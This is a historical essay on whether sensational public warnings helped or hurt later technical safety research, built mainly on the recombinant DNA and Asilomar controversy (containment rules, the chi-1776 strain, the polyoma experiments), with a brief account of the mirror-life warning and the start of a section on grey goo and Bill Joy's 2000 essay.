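# Did sensational early warnings help or hurt later technical safety research?

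## What the question asks and how history can answer it

The public first heard about several technologies and natural hazards through frightening stories, before specialists had done much work on their risks. In the 1970s the story was that laboratory bacteria might start a plague. Around 2000 it was "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic self-copying machines that consumes the living world. Specialists later did slower technical work on many of these subjects, measuring the danger or building protections against it. This report asks whether the early stories caused that work to go better or worse, and the historical evidence is mixed.

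The question is hard partly because the same story can both help and hurt research. Public fear gives politicians a reason to fund it, but can also make the researchers look foolish or irrelevant. American worries about television in the mid-twentieth century had roughly this effect. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a US Media Task Force that reviewed the science and named television violence as a major contributor to violence in the country, although important studies had already found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* still urged professionals not to play down the effect merely because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research". Scientists had gained a place in the debate, but the worried public used only the parts of their work that matched its fears.

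### Terms and outcomes

A sensational warning is a claim of vivid, large-scale harm that is made to a general audience and goes beyond the evidence of its time. *Narratives for Nanotech* (Toumey, 2005) collects several from the controversy over recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Jeremy Rifkin, a well-known critic of new technologies, wrote in *Mother Jones* in 1977 that "Only one accident is needed to endanger the future of mankind".

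An expert concern is a risk that specialists state in a form others can test or measure. Biologists in the same controversy pointed out that they were growing foreign DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium with many strains that live in the human gut, and that an altered strain might spread from the laboratory to people. Safety research is the technical work that follows from such a concern, such as testing whether the laboratory strain can survive in the gut or building a laboratory that prevents it from escaping. Public hearings and laws are not safety research, although either may force someone to do it.

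A sensational warning can be right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes this point using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of an alarm doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. The distinction between warning and concern applies to statements rather than people, since the same scientist may publish a calculation in a journal and a vision of catastrophe in a Sunday supplement.

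"Help" and "hurt" are too coarse to check against records. Four outcomes are easier to trace:

- money, meaning grants and budget lines for safety research;
- people, meaning how many researchers work on the hazard and whether students enter the field;
- standing, meaning whether scientists in neighbouring fields treat the work as real science, which shows in hiring, publication and membership of learned societies;
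- use, meaning whether regulators, engineers or companies act on the results.

Different measures of whether warnings helped research can move in opposite directions. Orben writes that work on social media and other new technologies now takes up a significant share of psychology's leading journals and conferences, which suggests that this research has gained people and standing. But Orben also argues that it is mostly inefficient and comes too late to guide policy, because psychologists treat each new technology as if nobody had studied radio or television before it. By the time they have results, the public is worrying about something else. These panics would therefore seem to help research if we counted only grants and papers, but would seem close to useless if we looked only at policy.

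### Two rival hypotheses

According to the attention hypothesis, alarm attracts attention that experts can then use. Governments can attend to only a few issues at once, and a specialist's report on an unfamiliar hazard seldom gets much notice. A frightening story brings the subject to legislators, who set up an office or a research programme. Its staff, its budget and the people who depend on it remain after the fear has faded.

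This extends an older idea. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages: a problem exists but few people notice it; the public discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm; people realise what a solution would cost; interest declines; and the issue enters a "post-problem" stage. Downs thought that problems that had been through the cycle continued to receive more attention and effort than those the public had not yet discovered.

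*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested that claim on the US federal government. It coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had at least one decade when this activity clearly peaked, and the peaks came during or just after the peak of public concern. For a group of areas including defence, welfare and transportation, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

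That figure is less reliable than it looks. Peters and Hogwood's "1930s" begin only in 1933 and their "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, so the later period has extra time in which to collect events. Transportation had 22 events in the twelve and a half years after its peak decade and 59 in the nearly twenty-seven years before it, so its yearly rate fell. Defence rose a great deal, but its peak was the Second World War, not a scare story. The evidence still supports a modest finding that bursts of political attention tend to leave organisations behind them. This remains the strongest point in favour of the attention hypothesis, since safety research needs steady funding more than a single good year.

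Alarm might also help technical researchers by making them look more sensible to funders in comparison. Herbert Haines looked for this effect in the American civil rights movement by tracking the money it received from foundations, churches, unions, corporations and government. According to a 1990 review in Southern Changes, he used this data to challenge the popular view that black radicals had harmed the mainstream movement, since support for moderate organisations rose as the radicals became prominent. The parallel with science is loose, because a novelist who imagines a plague does not compete with toxicologists for grants.

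The discredit hypothesis holds that alarm damages the credibility of whoever raises the subject next. On this account, an alarming story fixes an image in people's minds, and scientists in neighbouring fields, who think the image is nonsense, resent the attention it gets. They try to mark certain people and ideas as outside real science, which sociologists call boundary work. Young researchers notice and avoid the subject. When a careful specialist later raises a smaller and better-supported risk, people hear it as the old story.

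The best material on this question is in Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It examines cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build products atom by atom. Advocates of both sought a mass audience before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the established scientists in neighboring fields. For cryonics, these were cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists out, passed over colleagues with cryonics connections for promotion within those societies, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Some established scientists also wrongly believed that the media coverage had brought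 the newcomers substantial funding, and this belief evidently hurt the newcomers' standing.

This evidence calls for caution. The advocates were mostly promising benefits rather than warning of a threat, and the account of the cryobiologists' behaviour comes from the side that was harmed. Muehlhauser is also very uncertain whether the hostility made much difference, and allows that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. Still, the mechanism only requires publicity to run far ahead of results, which can happen with warnings as well as promises.

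Journalism may add to the damage. The environmental writer Donella Meadows (1995) complained that reporters discover a danger, seek out extremists and goad them into dramatic statements, then, once everyone is scared enough, find a few doubters and write the backlash. Toumey saw something similar in nanotechnology, where the most shrill critics and the most excited promoters crowded out the more careful positions in the middle, where most expert concerns lie.

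The two hypotheses can both be true, because the attention hypothesis mainly predicts changes in a field's money and people, while the discredit hypothesis mainly predicts changes in its standing and whether its work gets used. A field's history could confirm both, or confirm one in the first five years and the other in the next twenty.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose spending on the safety of a technology doubles in the two years after a best-selling thriller about it. The thriller may have caused the increase, but the technology may also have reached the shops in those years, or specialists may have been lobbying for the money since long before the book came out. If the alarm helped, the research would have received less money without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, which is called the counterfactual. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political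 Science*, observes that political scientists routinely use counterfactuals to judge causes, and that the standing of the method is unclear.

Sekhon adds in *Quality Meets Quantity* that, because causes in history seldom work every time, we should compare the chance of the outcome given the cause with the chance of the outcome without it. Suppose eight out of ten fields with a famous scare went on to receive safety funding. This would not be evidence that scares increase funding if eight out of ten fields without one received it too.

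An accident occasionally supplies the missing comparison. Researchers wanted to know whether coverage in *The New York Times* leads scientists to cite a medical paper more often, or whether the newspaper's editors simply pick papers that scientists would have cited anyway. During a three-month strike, the staff kept preparing an edition of record but the newspaper did not distribute it, so the researchers knew which papers the editors had chosen even though readers never saw the coverage. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* explains that the researchers compared *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the newspaper had covered with similar ones it had not, both in normal times and during the strike. *How do the media report cancer research?* reports that coverage had a marked effect on citations. The latter study looked for the same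 effect from the BBC's website but, without a strike, could only compare each paper's citations with the number typical for its journal.

Historians have no natural experiment for grey goo, such as a strike that interrupted news coverage. For most sensational warnings, they must rely on weaker evidence: whether funding had begun to change before the story broke, what reasons funders recorded at the time, and how a similar field developed without a scare. The recorded reasons need careful reading, since an official may mention a popular fear because it helps at a budget hearing. It is fairly easy to argue that a scare changed the next year's budget, but very hard to argue that it changed the state of a science thirty years later.

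Even when a response immediately follows a warning, the timing can mislead us about the cause. Lichtenberg compares two resignation posts by AI company employees with nearly the same message. One drew 6.1 million views in 2024. The other passed 100 million within days in September 2026, and prominent politicians responded within about 48 hours. Between the two posts, American opinion had turned against the data centres that AI companies build. The later post came before the politicians' reaction, but that order doesn't show how much of the reaction it caused.

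### Which alarms people remember

Famous alarms are a poor sample of all alarms. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a pair of European reports on past hazards, is a standard source of examples, but Hansen and Tickner note in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in most of its cases, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Anyone who learned history from those reports would conclude that warnings are usually right and usually ignored. Collections of old panics have the opposite bias and make warnings seem usually silly. Orben, for example, opens with an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children in a study were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas.

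Both kinds of collection leave out forgotten warnings that came to nothing. They would also miss any line of safety research that a scare ended at the start, because it would have left few papers and no institute or veterans to write its history. Such a case would matter a good deal for the discredit hypothesis.

People then choose among the remembered cases to suit themselves. When Toumey wrote, the public had barely heard of nanotechnology, and commentators were predicting its reception from the history of some earlier technology. Toumey compared this to the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski's account of myth in the Trobriand Islands, where people told stories about their ancestors to justify present landholdings. General laws were no better, since the eight plausible rules Toumey listed about new technologies formed four contradictory pairs, with real examples of each rule. In one pair,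 a costly technology does best under patents and private ownership, but also under public funding and regulation.

Toumey acknowledged that any comparison is selective and stated which features his relied on. He chose hype as the feature and compared nanotechnology with recombinant DNA and cold fusion, the supposed discovery in 1989 of a way to get limitless energy from a simple electrolytic cell. Both attracted wild promises, but only recombinant DNA attracted wild fears. Toumey's explanation was that everyone expected to benefit about equally from cold fusion, while gene splicing seemed to give great power to a few experts. If that is right, the public's reaction depends partly on who seems to hold the power, and not on exaggeration alone.

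Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, genetically modified crops, the Y2K computer bug, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence are useful cases to compare. In each, a vivid public warning came before or alongside most of the technical safety work, and how that work later fared varies across the cases. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, distinguishes case studies that generate hypotheses from those that test them. These seven are better suited to generating hypotheses because they are famous and their outcomes are known. They can show how a warning helped or hurt, and can disprove any claim that warnings always do one or the other, but they cannot show how often each happens.

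## Recombinant DNA: alarm that paid for tests and then faded

Gene splicing moves a piece of DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. A researcher removes the plasmids and opens them with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA only at particular points, then cuts DNA from a frog or a virus the same way. The cut ends stick together, so some loops close up with foreign DNA inside. The researcher returns these loops to living bacteria, which copy the foreign DNA whenever they divide. Bernard Talbot, an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), stressed in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the result is not half bacterium and half frog. The added DNA usually comes to less than one part in a thousand.

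Biologists worried about a few specific genes. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. An escaped strain might carry the tumour genes into the human gut. Others later worried about genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. For any of these to cause an epidemic, the bacteria would have to leave the laboratory, survive in someone's intestine, use the foreign gene and then spread to other people. Researchers could test each of those steps, which probably explains why this fear led to experiments more easily than most.

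### From a telephone call to Asilomar

Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, reconstructed what followed from archives and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He reports that Pollack reminded Berg that SV40 makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that Pollack later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that step of the experiment. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz had already taken a course at MIT that covered the dangers of gene manipulation, and weighed the project's hazards against its value for cancer research.

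In January 1973 Berg brought about a hundred scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any of the viruses they reviewed caused cancer in people. Some unusually useful data came from an accident in which the virus SV40 contaminated early polio vaccine. Several million people had received contaminated doses without any apparent change in their cancer rates. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who was more cautious than most, recalled feeling less worried after the meeting. The organisers made no effort to invite the press. This first round of expert concern therefore reduced fear a little, before most of the public had heard about the possible danger.

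Worry returned in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids that he and Stanley Cohen had used a restriction enzyme to join two plasmids. Someone in the audience called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the request in *Science* that September. The Academy then asked Berg for help.

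In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, later known as the Berg letter, in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. They also asked NIH to write safety rules and proposed an international conference. Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed it.

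About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with 16 journalists who had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. The scientists had few data and little relevant expertise. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in epidemics of gut infection, asked members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might treat a researcher whose bacteria hurt someone. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement, so fear of lawsuits and outside regulation may have mattered as well as fear of disease.

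On the last morning, all but four or five participants supported a provisional statement that allowed most experiments to resume with precautions matched to their estimated risk. James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the Berg letter, voted against it. A new NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

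### What the public debate added

The scientists' two letters were fairly restrained. Singer and Söll wrote of new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", some of which might prove hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. Berg's committee gave the example of *E. coli* passing new DNA to other gut bacteria. Both letters stated expert concerns before anyone had measured the risks.

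The public had already encountered a more frightening scenario in Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a lethal microbe that reaches Earth on a satellite, which came out in 1969, two years before Pollack's telephone call. The novel has nothing to do with gene splicing, but Berg and Singer blame its popularity for fanning public fear, together with the "what ifs" of both serious and demagogic commentators. This is the impression of two participants, who offer no measurement of the novel's effect. By then, real research had also given newspapers reason to worry. Yi notes that *The New York Times* ran a piece called "Playing with Biological Fire" in December 1969, after Harvard scientists isolated a single gene and themselves warned of how people might misuse such work.

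Some of the most lurid language came from scientists. In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in *Science* of Dr. Frankenstein "producing his little biological monsters", and Singer and Berg published a reply. Fogelman, in an article on biotechnology regulation, lists Chargaff's remark alongside reports of a "strange orange-eyed creature" and a "hairy nine-foot creature", which Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate. In the same period, Jeremy Rifkin warned that a single accident could endanger mankind.

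The best-known local hearings were in Cambridge, Vellucci's city. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to the Harvard and MIT experiments that required tighter containment, while a citizens' board studied the danger. According to Talbot, the board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. They listened to more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed the next month. After studying the subject at length, the board had reached a conclusion close to that of the scientists, even though the hearings had begun amid talk of monsters.

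Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees. The bills' supporters mostly wanted to extend the NIH rules to private companies, but they disagreed on the details, and no bill reached the floor of either chamber. New York, Maryland and several towns passed rules of their own.

The moratorium, Asilomar and the NIH committee grew out of expert concern, and all came before the Cambridge hearings and the bills. Fiction and the press may have made scientists more anxious to be seen acting responsibly, but *The Andromeda Strain* should not be credited with creating the safety effort. In 1976 and 1977, public alarm could still affect how much proof of safety the scientists had to provide, and how quickly.

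### A bacterium that could not survive outside

NIH issued its full guidelines in mid-1976. *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, from NIH, records that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. NIH assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 meant the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P3 required, among other things, that air flow inwards through the whole room. At P4, researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

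The other half of the system was biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner had promoted at Asilomar. A careless researcher can carry bacteria out of even an expensive laboratory on a sleeve, but this matters less if the bacteria will soon die. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes three levels. EK1 used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to alter K-12 so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they had to confirm that an EK2 organism was safe by feeding it to animals.

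The EK2 standard was demanding, but it would still permit around ten survivors from a spilled millilitre of dense culture, which can hold about a billion bacteria. NIH used biological containment alongside physical barriers rather than in place of them.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who produced the best-known EK2 strain, had been one of the more worried scientists. A month after the Berg letter appeared, he argued for tightening some of the restrictions in a 16-page memorandum to colleagues, and promised to stop some experiments already under way. His group then spent more than a year disabling K-12. They finished in 1976 and named the strain chi-1776, after the bicentennial of American independence.

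Chi-1776 could not make several substances that it needed. *DSM 3804*, the strain's entry in the German culture collection DSMZ, lists diaminopimelic acid, threonine, methionine, biotin, and thymine or thymidine. Diaminopimelic acid is the most important of these for safety. *E. coli* uses it to build its cell wall, and people do not make it, so a bacterium growing in the gut without it would burst. Without thymine or thymidine, the strain could not keep copying its DNA.

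A chance mutation might have repaired a single defect, so Curtiss used several. CGSC's *Strain χ1849*, an American bacterial collection's catalogue entry for an ancestor of Chi-1776, lists a fault in one gene for making diaminopimelic acid and a deletion that removed another gene in the same pathway. A bacterium cannot easily recover a missing gene. The same deletion explains why the bacteria needed threonine, methionine and biotin. A separate deletion removed a gene for repairing damage from ultraviolet light. Chi-1776 later lost the ability to make thymine.

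The finished strain was sensitive to sunlight, traces of detergent, and human body temperature (37°C). This made it safer but harder to work with, since badly rinsed glassware could ruin an experiment. Researchers used it anyway, and not only to study risk. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, a cancer study, used chi-1776 to grow the viral genes that it then tested in rat cells.

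Chi-1776 is a very clear example of safety research because Curtiss built the strain to prevent a stated hazard. Participants at Asilomar had asked for such a strain, and most of the work was done before Congress began to debate its bills, so expert concern is enough to explain the work.

### The Falmouth workshop and the polyoma experiments

In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether laboratory *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. They agreed that the laboratory strain, K-12, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. A bacterium needs several abilities at once to cause epidemics, including the ability to compete with the bacteria already in the gut. K-12 lacked these abilities after decades in laboratories, and adding a gene for a toxin would not restore the others.

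Much of this reasoning was available earlier. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that one working group had made similar calculations, but that the debate moved too fast for anyone to think them over. Falmouth seems to have succeeded mainly because it gave people who understood gut infections time to discuss them. But the workshop's findings about K-12 did not settle what would happen if a researcher used a hardier strain, or if K-12 on a rare occasion passed a plasmid to one. Critics were still asking NIH for tests with wild strains in 1980.

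Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested the tumour-virus fear directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn hamsters. They spliced its complete DNA into plasmids or bacterial viruses and grew the combination in weakened *E. coli*, working in a P4 laboratory because the 1976 rules demanded very strict containment for DNA from such viruses. Then they gave mice the products by mouth or injection and checked for polyoma infection. Infection was a more sensitive test than cancer, since even a small amount of working virus would multiply in a mouse and provoke antibodies.

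Living bacteria that carried polyoma DNA in plasmids did not infect the mice. This result would mean little if the mice had been resistant or the DNA defective, so the group also tested the viral DNA without bacteria, in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979). Injected bare DNA did infect mice, though it was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the intact virus. Between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram was enough on average. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times the dose that worked by injection, did not become infected.

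These numbers make the negative result with bacteria more convincing because they show that the mice could catch polyoma and that the DNA was active, yet putting the DNA inside the weakened bacteria prevented infection. The numbers also suggest that swallowing viral DNA is much less dangerous than having it injected. The experiments covered only one virus and a weakened bacterial host, and they did not test toxin genes.

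Opponents read the same work differently. They pointed out that bare viral DNA could infect animals and that some gene-spliced material had caused tumours in hamsters. An environmental column in Grist, relaying the research of the historian Susan Wright, goes further, saying that the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The second claim looks wrong, or at least too broad, because *Science* published a paper on the hamster tests in 1979, and critics of NIH were citing it by January 1980.

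Wright's evidence about how NIH's advisers chose the experiment is harder to dismiss. The column quotes a transcript of their planning meeting. One participant said using known pathogens would go "politically in the wrong direction even though scientifically it does make more sense". Another called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". They wanted "a slick *New York Times* kind of experiment".

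This is the best evidence in the episode that public alarm caused a particular piece of safety research. It also shows that the alarm affected the design, because the advisers wanted a result that would calm people and so were less willing to try the combinations most likely to produce trouble. But the NIH rules already required a weakened host for tumour-virus DNA, so the researchers could not have used an ordinary strain. Testing a mouse virus in mice was also demanding in some respects, because polyoma infects them readily. The transcript should lower our confidence in NIH's choice of what to test for more than in its measurements.

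### Money, timing and the relaxed rules

The controversy brought money to risk research, but the amount is hard to establish. NIH paid for risk-assessment experiments, and Talbot's history lists the programme's plans, workshops and annual updates but gives no budget. By the mid-1980s, other agencies were also paying for risk assessment. In 1986 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, compiled estimates of what five federal agencies spent on biotechnology risk assessment in fiscal year 1985. It had to collect them from budget and programme offices, which suggests that risk assessment was not yet a standard budget line. The spending fits the attention hypothesis, but we can't tell from it how much more NIH spent because of alarmed newspaper coverage than it would have spent because of Berg alone.

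Published results from the best-designed tests could not have been the main public justification for the first big relaxation of the NIH guidelines, because they appeared after it. In December 1978, NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones altogether. The main polyoma papers came out in 1979. NIH proposed a formal plan for a risk-assessment programme only in April of that year, and the plan became final in September. The relaxation did follow the Falmouth meeting, further meetings on viruses and plant diseases, and several years of uneventful laboratory work. NIH then kept revising the rules about every three months, and Talbot says that risk experiments provided part of the support for the changes.

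A study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that the fears of dangerous new microbes had been largely ill-founded. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported in 1981 that most biologists in the field had come to the same view over the previous few years. The study added that the techniques were not "totally without risk" and that work on disease-causing organisms still needed strict controls.

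The safety rules also hindered safety research. In the preface to a later memoir, Fredrickson writes that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how large the risks were. For example, the polyoma team needed one of the few laboratories suitable for handling the deadliest pathogens before it could test whether tumour-virus genes were dangerous in bacteria. Asilomar's participants had faced a similar problem, since some of the experiments they postponed could have answered their questions.

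The research recovered quickly. Within a few years, bacteria were making human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and by 1983 Talbot counted millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, with no demonstrated harm. Commercial pressure meanwhile grew. Stanford filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi also describes a university team that broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Some scientists were clearly impatient, and they had a financial reason to want reassuring results.

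### Whether the system worked

Judging their own work twenty years later, Berg and Singer say that openness about the uncertainties gained scientists public trust and helped prevent restrictive national legislation. They also credit the government for adopting strict rules that it could loosen as knowledge grew.

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, came to a similar conclusion in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the bigger mistake was that the 1976 rules had no clear procedure for changing them, so any proposal to revise them looked like an attempt to break them. By 1979 Singer, one of the first to call for caution, was complaining that the committee was loosening the rules too slowly. Walters does not say how he arrived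 at his estimate, but it seems plausible. About four and a half years passed between the Berg letter and the December 1978 revision, and most experiments continued under restrictions for much of that time.

Watson disagreed and came to regret signing the Berg letter. He had taken safety seriously before. At the 1973 conference, when another scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if cancer could be controlled, Watson objected that the victims might have nothing to do with the research. He said the National Cancer Institute should either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless. But by the second Asilomar meeting he wanted to end the moratorium without the elaborate categories that others proposed, and Singer asked what had changed in six months. His complaint looks stronger in hindsight because the feared organisms have not appeared, but nobody in 1974 had the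 evidence to rule them out.

Other critics thought the scientists had been too narrow and had given up their caution too easily. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, among others whom Yi discusses, faulted Asilomar for treating a public question as a technical one. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, because time was short and these applications were remote. *Dealing With Experts*, by Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued that estimates of risk and benefit depended partly on values, and that molecular biologists did not know enough to guess at ecological effects. Even Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the final statement, regretted that no ecologists with a wider view had come.

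Wright's *Molecular Politics* argues that people constructed the agreement that followed for political reasons. Its chapter on risk assessment, "Defusing the Controversy", examines Falmouth and two related meetings. The transcript partly supports her argument. But a political motive does not make a finding false, and the later record mostly supports the experts on the question they chose to answer, whether K-12 would become dangerous. It supports them much less on the questions they left out. The long-running dispute over genetically modified crops suggests that laboratory accidents had never been the main worry for some members of the public.

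### Katja Grace's case study and the mirror-life warning

People who want to give early warnings about other technologies have studied Asilomar closely. Grace (2015) wrote *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with dangers from advanced AI, to learn whether scientists had ever dealt successfully with a risk as new and uncertain as AI. She found several similarities, including speculative arguments that crossed many disciplines, but in 1975, unlike with AI, some of the leading researchers in the field were themselves organising the response. Most of the precautions would have been of little use if recombinant DNA was harmless, but better physical safety in laboratories would still have helped, because many newcomers from chemistry had little training in handling microbes. Berg later named this improvement as one of the most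 important results.

In a December 2024 article in *Science*, 38 scientists gave a warning that resembled the Berg letter. They described the danger of mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it either. The group thought building one was at least a decade away and urged scientists not to try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some members had previously been working towards mirror cells.

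The group that warned about mirror life avoided some of the weaknesses of the 1974 warning. It published a technical report of about 300 pages with its article, and it included immunologists and ecologists, whose absence or shortage had troubled people at Asilomar. Two months later, several hundred people gathered at the same conference centre for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting. They discussed mirror life among other subjects, and this time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda.

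The overestimated hazards of the 1970s did not prevent prominent biologists from warning of a new one. The recombinant DNA precedent surely made the new warning easier to give in small ways, by providing a familiar example and even a meeting place. But nobody can say whether the 38 scientists would have kept quiet without it, since biologists had also lived through a pandemic and decades of argument about dangerous pathogens.

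### The four outcomes

Safety research gained money, but most of the initial push came from scientists. The strongest case for crediting public alarm is the polyoma experiments, whose planners had newspaper readers in mind. Public alarm may also have made officials more willing to pay for later tests.

The scare had a smaller effect on the research workforce. Curtiss, Rowe and Martin were established researchers who applied their existing skills to the problem, and there is little sign that a large new profession formed to study the risks of gene splicing. The scare did leave behind the NIH committee and more formal safety committees at universities, which is broadly what one would expect from Peters and Hogwood's work on government organisations.

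The researchers who raised the concern kept their standing. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980, and Singer remained a leading figure in American science. This is evidence against a simple version of the discredit hypothesis, but Berg and Singer were unusually protected because they were insiders warning about their own field and helped withdraw the warning when the evidence changed. Critics further from the centre of the field had less influence over which risks NIH studied.

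NIH used the results more thoroughly than is usual in other fields. It approved weakened strains, cited expert findings when it loosened the rules, and kept revising them as experience accumulated. The sensational warnings probably did modest good here by adding pressure for proof, though with some delay and with tests that planners chose partly for reassurance. Expert concern would very likely have produced most of the same research without the warnings.

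## Grey goo and the exclusion of molecular manufacturing

Biologists could feed altered bacteria to mice and see what happened, but nobody could run a test like that on grey goo because the machines existed only as a design on paper. The argument about safety therefore soon turned into an argument about whether the design could work at all.

In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which he later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), K. Eric Drexler complained that technology still handles atoms in "unruly herds". A chemist mixes trillions of molecules and lets them collide. Drexler wanted machines, which he called assemblers, that would carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot and bond it there. He later called the whole technology molecular manufacturing. He expected it to make almost any product cheaply, cure most diseases and open up the solar system.

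*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description of an assembler as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device reads instructions from a molecular tape and converts them into arm movements. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses them one by one onto the workpiece. With the right tape and a supply of chemicals, a somewhat larger machine could build a copy of itself, including the tape.

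Drexler allowed a billion atoms for this larger machine, several times what his list of parts required, and assumed that it could place a million atoms a second. Copying would then take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also started copying, the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds and reach 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, in the same time. A billion carbon atoms weigh roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the machines would together weigh a tonne after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours. After another 20 hours, they would weigh as much as the Earth.

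As Drexler noted, the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before that. Grey goo requires a much more capable machine that can move around outdoors and make its parts out of living things. He described this possibility in a later chapter, where artificial "bacteria" out-compete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The book mentions grey goo by name in only two paragraphs and a note.

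### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought grey goo to a wide audience with his essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it reassuring. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, another physicist told him that electronic components made of single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to the book and was alarmed by its chapters on danger, which he had largely forgotten. He now thought that assemblers would probably arrive within 20 years, and that small groups could use them to cause mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials.

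The Register (2000), a British technology news site, called Joy's essay "landmark" and "scary stuff". Joy was hard to dismiss as a crank because he had designed widely used software and microprocessors. But his evidence was thin. A circuit with molecular components cannot copy itself, and he had no new results on machines that could.

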